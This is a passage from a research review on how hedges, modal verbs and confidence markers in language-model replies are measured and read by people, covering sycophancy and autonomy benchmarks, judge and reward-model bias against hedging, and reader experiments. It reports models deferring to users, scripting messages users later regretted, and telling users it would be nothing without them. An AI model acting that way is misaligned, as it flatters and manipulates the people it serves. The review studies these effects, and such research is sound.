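The same sentence can get opposite results on these measures. In the table, the entries for indirect language follow from the definition of that term, and the entries for action distortion follow from the phrase cues.

| Measure | Judge | "You might consider leaving" | "You should leave" | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen: modal ratio | Word list | Lowers the score | Raises the score | 50 pairs, but not for modals |
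| Cheng and colleagues: indirect language | GPT-4o | Indirect, so possibly sycophantic | Direct | Three annotators, 150 examples |
| Sharma and colleagues: action distortion | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mild | Moderate or severe | One rater, 50 conversations |
| Fonseca and colleagues: autonomy support | GPT-5.4 | No stated rule | No stated rule | None |
| Manir and Oates: autonomy support | Small trained model | No stated rule | No stated rule | One annotator, 24 pairs |

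Training a model to do well on indirect language would replace "you might consider" with "you should", while training it to reduce action distortion would reverse the change. Van Nuenen treats "you deserve better" as stopping short of permission, but Sharma and colleagues list it beside "you must leave" as an example of a model prescribing what to do about a relationship.

Human experiments on controlling language favour the gentler phrase, although they changed other wording along with the modals. The case for treating the gentler phrase as a fault is weaker. Another ELEPHANT example concerns a woman who thinks her boyfriend is lying to her. Judging by the reply, he has also stolen medication from her. The human answer is "End it", while GPT-4o lists "a few steps you might consider taking", beginning with open communication and professional help. ELEPHANT uses this example to illustrate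 a different label, "indirect action", for advice that would leave a person's situation largely unchanged.

That label describes the fault better. If GPT-4o had written "you must communicate openly", the advice would have been firmer but no more useful. "You might consider ending it" would have offered the missing option and still left the decision to her.

The Claude conversations also suggest that wording is a minor part of the problem. In conversations where Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential for action distortion, the most common mechanism was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote the whole message for a user to send. Direct commands were less common. Claude can script a break-up text without writing "you should", but some users who sent its words to partners or relatives soon regretted it and felt that the message wasn't their own.

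A judge can also give wording too much weight. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues had a model grade responses on whether they supported disempowerment. The model sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version included a phrase such as "but you know best".

On this evidence, "you might consider" probably puts less pressure on a user than "you should." Whether the advice supports the user's autonomy depends more on which options it includes and who makes the decision.

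The instructions for rating action distortion count step-by-step directions as a risk even in an emergency, if they become a pattern. But Sharma and colleagues say that safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute danger. Telling the woman with the controlling husband to plan how to leave might raise the rating and still be what she needs.

Giving permission does not always respect someone's freedom either. Some users in the same study addressed Claude as "Master" and asked "may I" before making everyday decisions. Replying "you may" would confirm that the decision was Claude's to make. By contrast, telling the woman on Reddit "You are allowed to have friends" denies that the decision was ever her husband's.

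### Users' own reports

The obvious test of autonomy support is whether users feel free to decide for themselves, but none of these studies compares modal verbs with users' reports of how free they felt. Van Nuenen analysed only text, as did Cheng and colleagues. Fonseca and colleagues studied conversations in which the people seeking help were simulated.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. But approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by expressing regret. People can evidently welcome advice that makes a decision for them, so approval at the time doesn't show that they felt free to decide for themselves. A more direct test would be to show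 people the same advice with only "should" changed to "could", then ask how free they felt to ignore it.

### A model's own autonomy

None of these studies validates "I want to", "I have to" or any other wording as a sign of a model's own autonomy, and the Claude conversations suggest that such words could be misleading. Some users required Claude to call them "Master" and to refer to itself as a servant. Others believed they were awakening a conscious AI, and Claude sometimes replied that it would be nothing without them. In both cases, Claude's statements about its own freedom followed a story the user had supplied.

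The phrase "I have to decline" is also hard to interpret. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a model may have learned the phrase as the usual way to refuse. Researchers could give a model the same request with and without a rule against answering it, and check whether "I have to" appears more often when the rule applies. A positive result would link the phrase to a real constraint, but it would not show that the model had any wish to answer.

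## Separating the markers from response quality, politeness and style

Answers that differ in hedging usually differ in other ways too. The difference in hedging can come from politeness, standard disclaimers, the user's own wording or the overall quality of the answer. Researchers can remove some of these confounds by counting hedges more carefully, but others require an experiment.

### Sorting hedges by what they do

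Polite writers hedge to spare the listener's feelings, as politeness theory predicts, so a researcher who simply counts hedges will mistake tact for doubt. Suppose a researcher compares a model's comments on weak and strong essays. The comments on weak essays contain more phrases such as "you could perhaps", because criticism calls for tact. The researcher might conclude that the model is less confident in its judgements of weak essays, although it may be more confident.

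Standard disclaimers can also mislead researchers. "This is general information and may not apply to you" can follow any medical answer, however confident the model is. If the model also makes most of its mistakes in medicine, that "may" will seem to predict errors. Researchers can avoid this by comparing medical answers with one another and setting aside sentences that recur almost word for word in answers to unrelated questions.

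A more general remedy is to have people read each hedge in context and record its function. Suppose model A writes 2.0 hedges per 100 words and model B writes 1.2. Coders judge that 40% of A's hedges and 75% of B's are epistemic, meaning that they express uncertainty about a claim.

| Invented example | All hedges per 100 words | Share that are epistemic | Epistemic hedges per 100 words | Other hedges per 100 words |
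|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 75% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Model A appears more doubtful when all hedges are counted, but Model B has the higher rate of epistemic hedges. A's lead came entirely from hedges with other functions, such as softening criticism. This reversal is fragile, because A would have led again, with 0.92, if the coders had classed 46% of its hedges as epistemic. Sadi and colleagues' raters at first agreed only moderately on which answers were hedged at all, so a difference as small as 0.1 would mean little without checking how well the coders agreed.

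A faster approximation to coding every hedge by hand is a narrow word list with a filter for negation, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. Their program still counted words inside quotations, so a "maybe" that the model quoted from a user's post would count as the model's own hedge. They left this uncorrected because quotations were rare in the explanations and seemed to have little effect on the totals. The error could matter more in ordinary chats, where a model may repeat much of what the user wrote.

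### Length, genre and the user's wording

Dividing the number of hedges by the number of words does not fully correct for length. A disclaimer with one hedge raises the rate by 2 per 100 words in a 50-word answer but by only 0.25 in a 400-word answer, so short answers can look more doubtful. Recording only whether an answer contains a hedge can make long answers look more doubtful, because they have more chances to include one. Comparing answers of similar length avoids both problems.

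*Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model replies matched in length and purpose. Earlier researchers had compared models' replies with replies from Reddit, which people may have written to inform rather than to comfort. Lee and colleagues instead asked a research assistant trained in psychology to write the reply most likely to help each person feel better, in 100 to 150 words. The models had the same length limits and were also told to be empathic. Raters saw the replies to each post unlabelled and in random order, and scored them for appropriateness and empathy.

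The study's design would also suit research on hedging, which the study did not examine. But hiding the author's identity leaves the writing style visible. Llama 2 used emojis in its replies, and each model wrote in a recognisable way, so some raters may have guessed which replies came from a machine. Matching texts by genre has a similar limit. It removes the difference between an essay and a chat, but a model can still write more formally than a person in either genre.

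A model may also pick up hedges from the user. People in conversation tend to adopt each other's wording, which linguists call accommodation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports that models in real chats do this too, and more than their users do. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) had models continue existing conversations between people and compared their replies with the original human ones. The models' style moved closer to that of the text they were given.

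If a model repeats hedges from the user's question, hedges could look like a sign of error. People often hedge when they ask about something difficult, as in "I think it might be an allergy, but could it be something else?" If the model repeats "might" and "could", its answers to hard questions will contain more hedges and more mistakes, even if its own uncertainty has no effect on its wording.

Paired prompts can separate the two explanations. A researcher asks the same question twice, changing only how the user words it, and compares the hedges in the replies. Both wordings must give the model the same information. "I think the pill was white" is weaker evidence about the pill than "the pill was white", so it would justify a more hedged reply. Changing "tell me" to "I was wondering if you could perhaps tell me" makes the user sound more hesitant without changing the information.

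*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious. These two effects are hard to separate in ordinary chats because people in serious situations are often anxious. Researchers can estimate each effect by writing a mild and a severe version of the same problem and wording each version both calmly and anxiously.

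### Judges that penalise hedges

To rule out response quality as a confound, researchers must measure it, and they often ask a language model to grade the answers. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists length and politeness among the features that can bias such judges. If hedges also bias them, the quality score partly measures hedging, and using it as a control would be circular.

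*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests this with the EMBER benchmark, which contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in a plain, a boosted and a hedged version. The judge also receives a reference answer and only has to decide whether the given answer is correct, so the markers shouldn't affect the verdict. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

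| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19.0 points when the answers were hedged. It also rejected more of the wrong answers (88.6%, up from 82.1%), which suggests that hedges made it more likely to mark an answer incorrect whether or not it was. Four of the five judges penalised hedges, while GPT-4 Turbo slightly favoured them.

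Hedging had almost no effect on human judges, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 questions was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. A sample that small could miss a bias of a few points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's. A strict judge could take one of the added hedges, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", as a refusal to answer, so phrases like it may account for some of the models' penalty.

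These were models from 2024 or earlier, but newer scoring programs have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, which score answers during post-training. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and looked for this order of scores:

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

A reward model should score a plain correct answer highest and a plain incorrect one lowest, because a warning of uncertainty makes a wrong answer less harmful. All five reward models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones by 22.6% on average. Training a chatbot on such scores may teach it to leave out useful warnings.

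The added phrase makes the answer seven words longer, and Fein and colleagues also found length biases in all five reward models. An older model scored long answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, probably because their developers had overcorrected. Testing a neutral phrase of the same length would show whether length caused any of the penalty.

Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's activations that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score plain answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. The models evidently contained some information about which answers should be hedged, but a general bias against hedging had obscured it.

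Other judges can score hedged text too highly, which is why *ClaimDiff-RL* penalizes hedging in image captions. A caption that describes a dog as "possibly" brown is harder to mark wrong than one that describes it as brown. Quality scores can therefore be biased for or against hedging, and researchers need to test their judge before using its scores as a control.

### Confident and cautious versions of research papers

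In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on 504 full papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which had accepted half of them. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a cautious one, with instructions not to change the scientific content. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the confident ones had 0.8. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

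All six models rated the confident version of a paper above the cautious one more often than the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, and rated the two equally for the rest. For 21.0% of the papers, it would have accepted only the confident version.

A comparison with two other styles helps to rule out rewriting itself as the cause. Claude Opus 5 also rewrote the papers to sound as if native or non-native English speakers had written them, and none of the six reviewers reliably preferred either style. When the researchers told reviewers to give weight to style, several favoured the native versions, so the test could detect a preference.

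The confident and cautious versions differed in boosters as well as hedges. To separate the two, the researchers used a program to insert or remove markers that appear on a word list. Each pair of figures below gives the percentage of papers for which the edited version got the higher rating, followed by the percentage for which the unedited version did.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
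|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add boosters to the cautious version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

All three reviewers gave lower ratings when hedges were added, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret as a penalty for hedging. But the reviewers also gave lower ratings when boosters were added, and a simple preference for confidence would predict the opposite. Both edits insert words into finished sentences, and a booster in a heavily hedged sentence can sound contradictory, so some of the penalty may be for clumsy writing. Inserting neutral words at the same rate would show how much. Clumsiness is less likely to explain the result with full rewrites, because Claude Opus 5 reworded whole sentences to fit.

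### When a rewrite changes too much

A rewriting experiment can isolate the effect of hedging only if the rewrite changes nothing else, but changing a modal verb can also change the claim. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage from their own paper. In the original, a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content" of a paper. The confident version replaces "should preserve" with "preserves", which turns a requirement into a statement of fact. A reviewer who preferred the confident version could be responding to the stronger claim as well as the more confident tone.

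By automatic checks, the rewrites stayed very close to the originals in meaning and vocabulary. On a stricter measure of factual consistency, where 1 is perfect, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. With hedges and boosters removed, the cautious versions scored 0.935, so much of the gap came from the markers. In a research paper, the markers' effect on the score is hard to call an error in the measure, because "the drug may reduce pain" is a weaker claim than "the drug reduces pain".

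A rewriter can also introduce changes that have nothing to do with hedging. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the original papers 5.29 on average, the confident versions 4.74 and the cautious versions 4.52. A researcher who compared only the originals with the cautious versions would have reported a penalty of 0.77 points for caution. But the confident versions, which had fewer hedges than the originals, also scored 0.55 points lower than the originals.

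Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a way to cancel such side effects. They rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites with each other, ignoring the score of the original. For an answer y that contains hedges, the estimated effect of hedging on a score R would be

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where Re(y, 0) is a rewrite of the answer without hedges, and Re(…, 1) is a second rewrite that puts hedges back. For an answer that starts without hedges, the order is reversed. If the rewriting model corrects spelling whenever it touches a text, both versions in the comparison have corrected spelling.

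Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have had no effect, whether a film review began with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with one. One such review got a reward score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero.

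The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without changing the effect of the attribute being studied. Corrected spelling probably satisfies the first assumption, but length does not, since adding hedges usually makes an answer longer and removing them makes it shorter. Researchers who used the method for hedges would still have to control for length and check that the second rewrite put the hedges back on the same claims.

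### Receptiveness without deference

A polite reply can also look like one that gives in to the user. Cheng and colleagues' ELEPHANT benchmark treats indirect wording and emotional validation as possible signs of sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and colleagues argue that these are also features of conversational receptiveness, the willingness to engage with opposing views, as measured by Yeomans and colleagues.

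Isley and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose those where the top comment said they were. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored replies from 0 to 4 on ten features, including hedging, acknowledgement and hostility. Its instructions excluded filler that doesn't really limit a claim, so the hedging score is closer to classifying hedges by function than to counting words. But "I think" and "in some cases" both earn credit, so the score still combines tact with doubt.

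To combine the ten scores, the researchers estimated weights from texts that Yeomans and colleagues had released with people's ratings of receptiveness. The weight was 0.107 for hedging and −0.351 for hostility. Going from no hedging to the maximum therefore adds 0.43 to a reply's receptiveness, while the same increase in hostility subtracts 1.40, so a reply can be receptive with hardly any hedges.

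The combined score correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.34 for existing word-counting software. This supports the combined score but does not validate the hedging score on its own. The rated texts also came from people discussing controversial topics, so applying the weights to moral advice from models assumes that the same wording signals receptiveness in both settings.

Replies that scored higher on receptiveness also tended to score higher on sycophancy (a correlation of 0.64). Isley and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human comments to be more receptive without changing their verdicts. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but nearly all of them now counted as validating. This was partly inevitable because the model had been instructed to show that it had listened, but it still shows that a reply's manner affects the sycophancy measures even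 when the reply tells the user they were wrong.

To measure deference itself, the researchers presented each story once in the user's own words and once as a story about "Person A", then compared the verdicts. A pair scored 1 if the model blamed the user less than it blamed Person A, 0 if it blamed the user more, and 0.5 if the verdicts matched. An average above 0.5 indicates deference.

| Model | Ordinary replies | Told to be receptive | Replied first, then rewrote receptively |
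|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Telling the models to be receptive made them more lenient towards the user. When they instead gave their ordinary reply first and then rewrote it to be more receptive, receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, but deference hardly changed. Wording can therefore become more receptive with little change in deference, although a general instruction to be receptive may increase both.

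It is reasonable to expect the same of hedging, which the rewriting instructions encouraged, but Isley and colleagues did not change hedging alone. Their measure of deference also ignores hedging by design. In one published pair, the model told the user without qualification that they were wrong to call a friend's opinion stupid, but said that Person A had acted "slightly wrongly". The judge treated the two verdicts as the same. If a model softened its verdicts this way only for users, this measure couldn't detect that form of deference.

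In a separate experiment, 200 people rated original replies and receptive rewrites without being told which was which. Rewrites of human comments scored 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, while rewrites of models' replies scored only 0.13 points higher. Adjusting for length barely changed either figure. Isley and colleagues think rewriting helped the models' replies less because they were already more receptive. Consistent with this, the preference for rewrites was smaller when the originals were more receptive.

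More polished writing may also have contributed. Each model rewrote its own replies, but GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote the comments by ordinary Reddit users, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have made them more fluent. Reber and colleagues' method could test this by having a model turn each receptive rewrite back into a blunt comment, so that people compare two equally polished versions.

### Adjusting for quality

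A good adviser may hedge where the evidence is weak and also leave the user a real choice. Hedging and autonomy support would then be correlated even if hedges did nothing to support autonomy. When researchers can only analyze existing answers, they often adjust for quality with a partial correlation, which estimates how the two measures relate among answers of equal quality.

In another invented example, hedging correlates with rated autonomy support at 0.40, and each of them correlates with rated quality at 0.60. With H for hedging, A for autonomy support and Q for quality, the partial correlation is

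r_HA·Q = (r_HA − r_HQ × r_AQ) / √((1 − r_HQ²)(1 − r_AQ²))

= (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.36))

= 0.04 / 0.64 ≈ 0.06

Nearly all of the original correlation has disappeared. If quality causes both hedging and autonomy support, the adjustment has removed a false finding.

The same three correlations could also arise if well-placed hedges make an answer better and better answers leave users freer to decide. Hedging would then support autonomy by improving quality, and holding quality constant would remove the effect the researcher wanted to measure. The formula gives 0.06 in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

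The result also depends on how reliably the raters measure quality. If the quality ratings had a reliability of 0.80, correcting for measurement error would raise both correlations with quality to about 0.67 and change the partial correlation from 0.06 to −0.09. A researcher could then report from the same answers that hedging slightly reduces autonomy support.

Researchers have good reason to treat well-placed hedging as part of response quality. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people accepted an AI partner's contributions to a shared task. When hedges appeared only on the wrong contributions, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the correct ones. When a less accurate method placed the hedges, some appeared on correct contributions, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Because the same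 kind of wording helped or harmed depending on where it appeared, a fair quality rating would have to take its placement into account.

The problem with controlling for response quality is clearest when quality includes correctness. A researcher who compares only equally correct answers can't test whether hedges predict errors, because the answers don't differ in correctness. For that question, it makes sense to control for topic, length and difficulty, but not correctness.

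For autonomy support, researchers could remove the hedges from each answer and have people who haven't seen the original rate the quality of what remains. That rating would reflect the content of the advice but not the placement of its hedges, so adjusting for it would remove less of the real effect. To test whether hedges cause anything, researchers would still have to randomly choose which claims to hedge before showing users the advice.

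## How readers take the markers in AI text

A hedge can influence a reader even if no doubt in the model produced it. People learn what "I'm not sure" means from other people, and a chatbot's "I'm not sure" looks the same. DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* that all language is fundamentally human. Zhang and Abdullah (2026), in *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, describe a common view that people spontaneously apply social norms to computers. If they do, a marker in AI text could have a psychological effect on readers without having a psychological source in the model.

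### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), researchers deliberately made hedging unrelated to doubt. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine, four right and four wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from real Microsoft Copilot responses.

Two groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and the other's were impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

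| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence and willingness to use the system, and made people more accurate. The hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, so they can't have helped people identify them. They probably improved accuracy because the system was wrong half the time and people were free to check its answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

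The researchers also asked participants why the system sometimes expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 said the system had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. This explanation was false, though it would be a sensible one for a person's hedge. Hedges made no significant difference to how humanlike participants found the system, so people did not need to see it as human to think this way.

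The study concludes that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence is mixed. The two hedged groups differed reliably only in willingness to use the system. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. The drop in the first-person group was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and could be due to chance. The pronoun may therefore affect people's opinion of the system more than their belief in a particular answer.

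### Hedges matched to the model's confidence

Hedges should be more useful when they match the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested this with 301 people. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

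Of the participants, 122 saw ordinary explanations. The other 179 saw explanations that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its actual confidence. To simulate a model whose wording reflects its confidence, the researchers then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when confidence was 0.65 or lower, and "sure" when it was above 0.75.

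The table gives AUROCs for the model's confidence and for the readers' estimates.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The matched phrases closed a third to two thirds of the gap between readers and the model. This is good evidence that people can use a model's hedges when the hedges are informative.

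The size of the improvement is less certain, because no participant saw a full set of matched explanations and the researchers chose the confidence cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations.

Recognising doubtful answers did not help people choose better ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants' own answers were no more accurate when the phrases matched the model's confidence. When participants disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People in the medical experiment could look things up, and a hedge is probably most useful to a reader who has another way to find the answer.

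Longer explanations also made people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it was correct, so length may offset some of the caution that a hedge produces.

### When a hedge misleads

Hedges in ordinary chatbot answers are closer to the random hedges than to the matched ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.57 in Sadi and colleagues' study. A reader who interprets these hedges as they would a knowledgeable person's doubts will often reject a correct answer.

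In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, poorly placed hedges made people reject correct contributions. The hedges were based on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which detected errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). However, the study's 210 participants were judging recordings, and they might have asked a live partner to clarify.

The medical experiment gives a rough idea of how the cost depends on a system's accuracy. In the impersonal group, people answered correctly more often with a hedge than without one when the AI was wrong (48.0% against 32.8%), but less often when it was right (83.1% against 94.8%). Suppose people reacted in the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time and hedged at random. The difference between hedged and unhedged answers, in percentage points, would be

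0.9 × (83.1 − 94.8) + 0.1 × (48.0 − 32.8) ≈ −9.0

People would therefore be about 9 points less accurate on the hedged answers. On these figures, random hedges make people less accurate overall when the system is right more than about 57% of the time.

This calculation assumes that people would not learn to ignore hedges from a reliable system. It also compares answers within one group. On questions the AI got right, people who never saw a hedge were correct 88.5% of the time, almost the same as the impersonal group's overall 88.7%. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from people trusting unhedged answers more when other answers have hedges.

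That extra trust is also a risk. One participant in the first-person group wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." This can be a reasonable way to judge a person, but Sadi and colleagues found that models don't hedge most of their wrong answers.

### Hedges that readers overlook

Readers don't respond to every hedge. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn, some worded confidently and some tentatively. Participants rated how confident each reply sounded on a seven-point scale. Tone made almost no difference to the ratings, although accuracy changed them by more than a point. For accurate advice, the published ratings average 5.39 with confident wording and 5.33 with tentative wording. For inaccurate advice, they average 4.01 and 4.10.

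The study was exploratory. Tone, accuracy and disclaimers did not vary independently, everyone saw the replies in the same order, and nobody checked beforehand that the tentative replies sounded tentative. One tentative reply reads, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", where "just" makes the problem sound minor. "I'm not sure, but" at the start of an answer is much easier to notice. Experiments with such prominent hedges may therefore find a larger effect than a single "probably" in the middle of a reply would have.

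Evidence from real chats is consistent with uncertainty cues having some effect on readers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user disputed the answer or asked for something to support it. Both reactions were generally more common after answers with uncertainty cues, and the association was slightly stronger for asking than for disputing. But difficult questions could produce both hedged answers and sceptical users, and the records don't show whether anyone checked an answer elsewhere.

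### "You should" against "perhaps you might consider"

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) reports the closest test of modal verbs in chatbot advice. In the experiment, 158 Americans imagined that they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure, and told a chatbot their plan. The chatbot replied directly to one group, as in "You should not buy a new larger television", and politely to another group, with phrases such as "Perhaps you might consider". Each person had two of these chats, on different subjects.

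| Measure | Direct | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 |
| Said they would change their plan | 10.8% | 32.7% |
| Said the reply had no effect on their plan | 52.0% | 27.3% |

The difference in perceived threat was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for such short messages. One person wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting the chatbot was right. People seem to resent orders from a chatbot much as they resent them from other people. But even the direct replies scored below the midpoint of the threat scale, and the intentions people reported were about imaginary plans.

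The experiment can't show how much of this came from "should", because the direct replies were often prohibitions, while the polite ones could be questions, give reasons or begin "I respect your choice". A third group read replies designed to sound as if the chatbot had let its disapproval slip. One called a meal "perhaps not the most health-conscious choice" before suggesting a salad. These replies also used "maybe" and "might", but people found them as threatening as the direct ones (2.83), which suggests that the implied criticism mattered more than the soft modals.

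Zhang and Abdullah compared assertive and suggestive recommendations from a shopping chatbot in an experiment with 312 people, but they also changed the options on the screen. Neither experiment separates the effect of "should" from that of "could", or tests "must" on its own. It is also unclear whether people later follow the advice. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* describes a meta-analysis that found a modest link between reactance and persuasion even in human health messages.

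### The same text with different labels

To test whether people apply human conventions to AI text, researchers can vary the stated author of the same text. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI or a human expert wrote the messages made no difference to that shift, although most people believed the label.

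AI labels can affect responses other than persuasion. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, readers who were told at the outset that AI had written a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information. A reader can think less of a message and still be persuaded by it. When nobody mentioned AI, readers of professional-quality messages did not suspect it, so such readers have no reason to interpret a hedge differently from one written by a person.

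*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* describes a preregistered experiment that attributed health advice to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse more credible, but they generally saw the AI advice as competent.

These experiments compare whole messages, so they don't show whether a label changes the effect of a particular word. People might trust a nurse more than a chatbot but lower their confidence by the same amount when either says "perhaps". Or they might take the nurse's "perhaps" as tact and the chatbot's as a sign of missing information.

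A direct test would cross the two factors. Some people would read advice with "should" and others the same advice with "could", and half of each group would believe that a person had written it. If E is the difference in perceived pressure between the two verbs, the claim about effect predicts that

E(AI label) − E(human label) = 0

The same design would work for comparing readers' confidence in a claim with and without "perhaps". With equal groups, detecting a difference between the two effects requires about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size.
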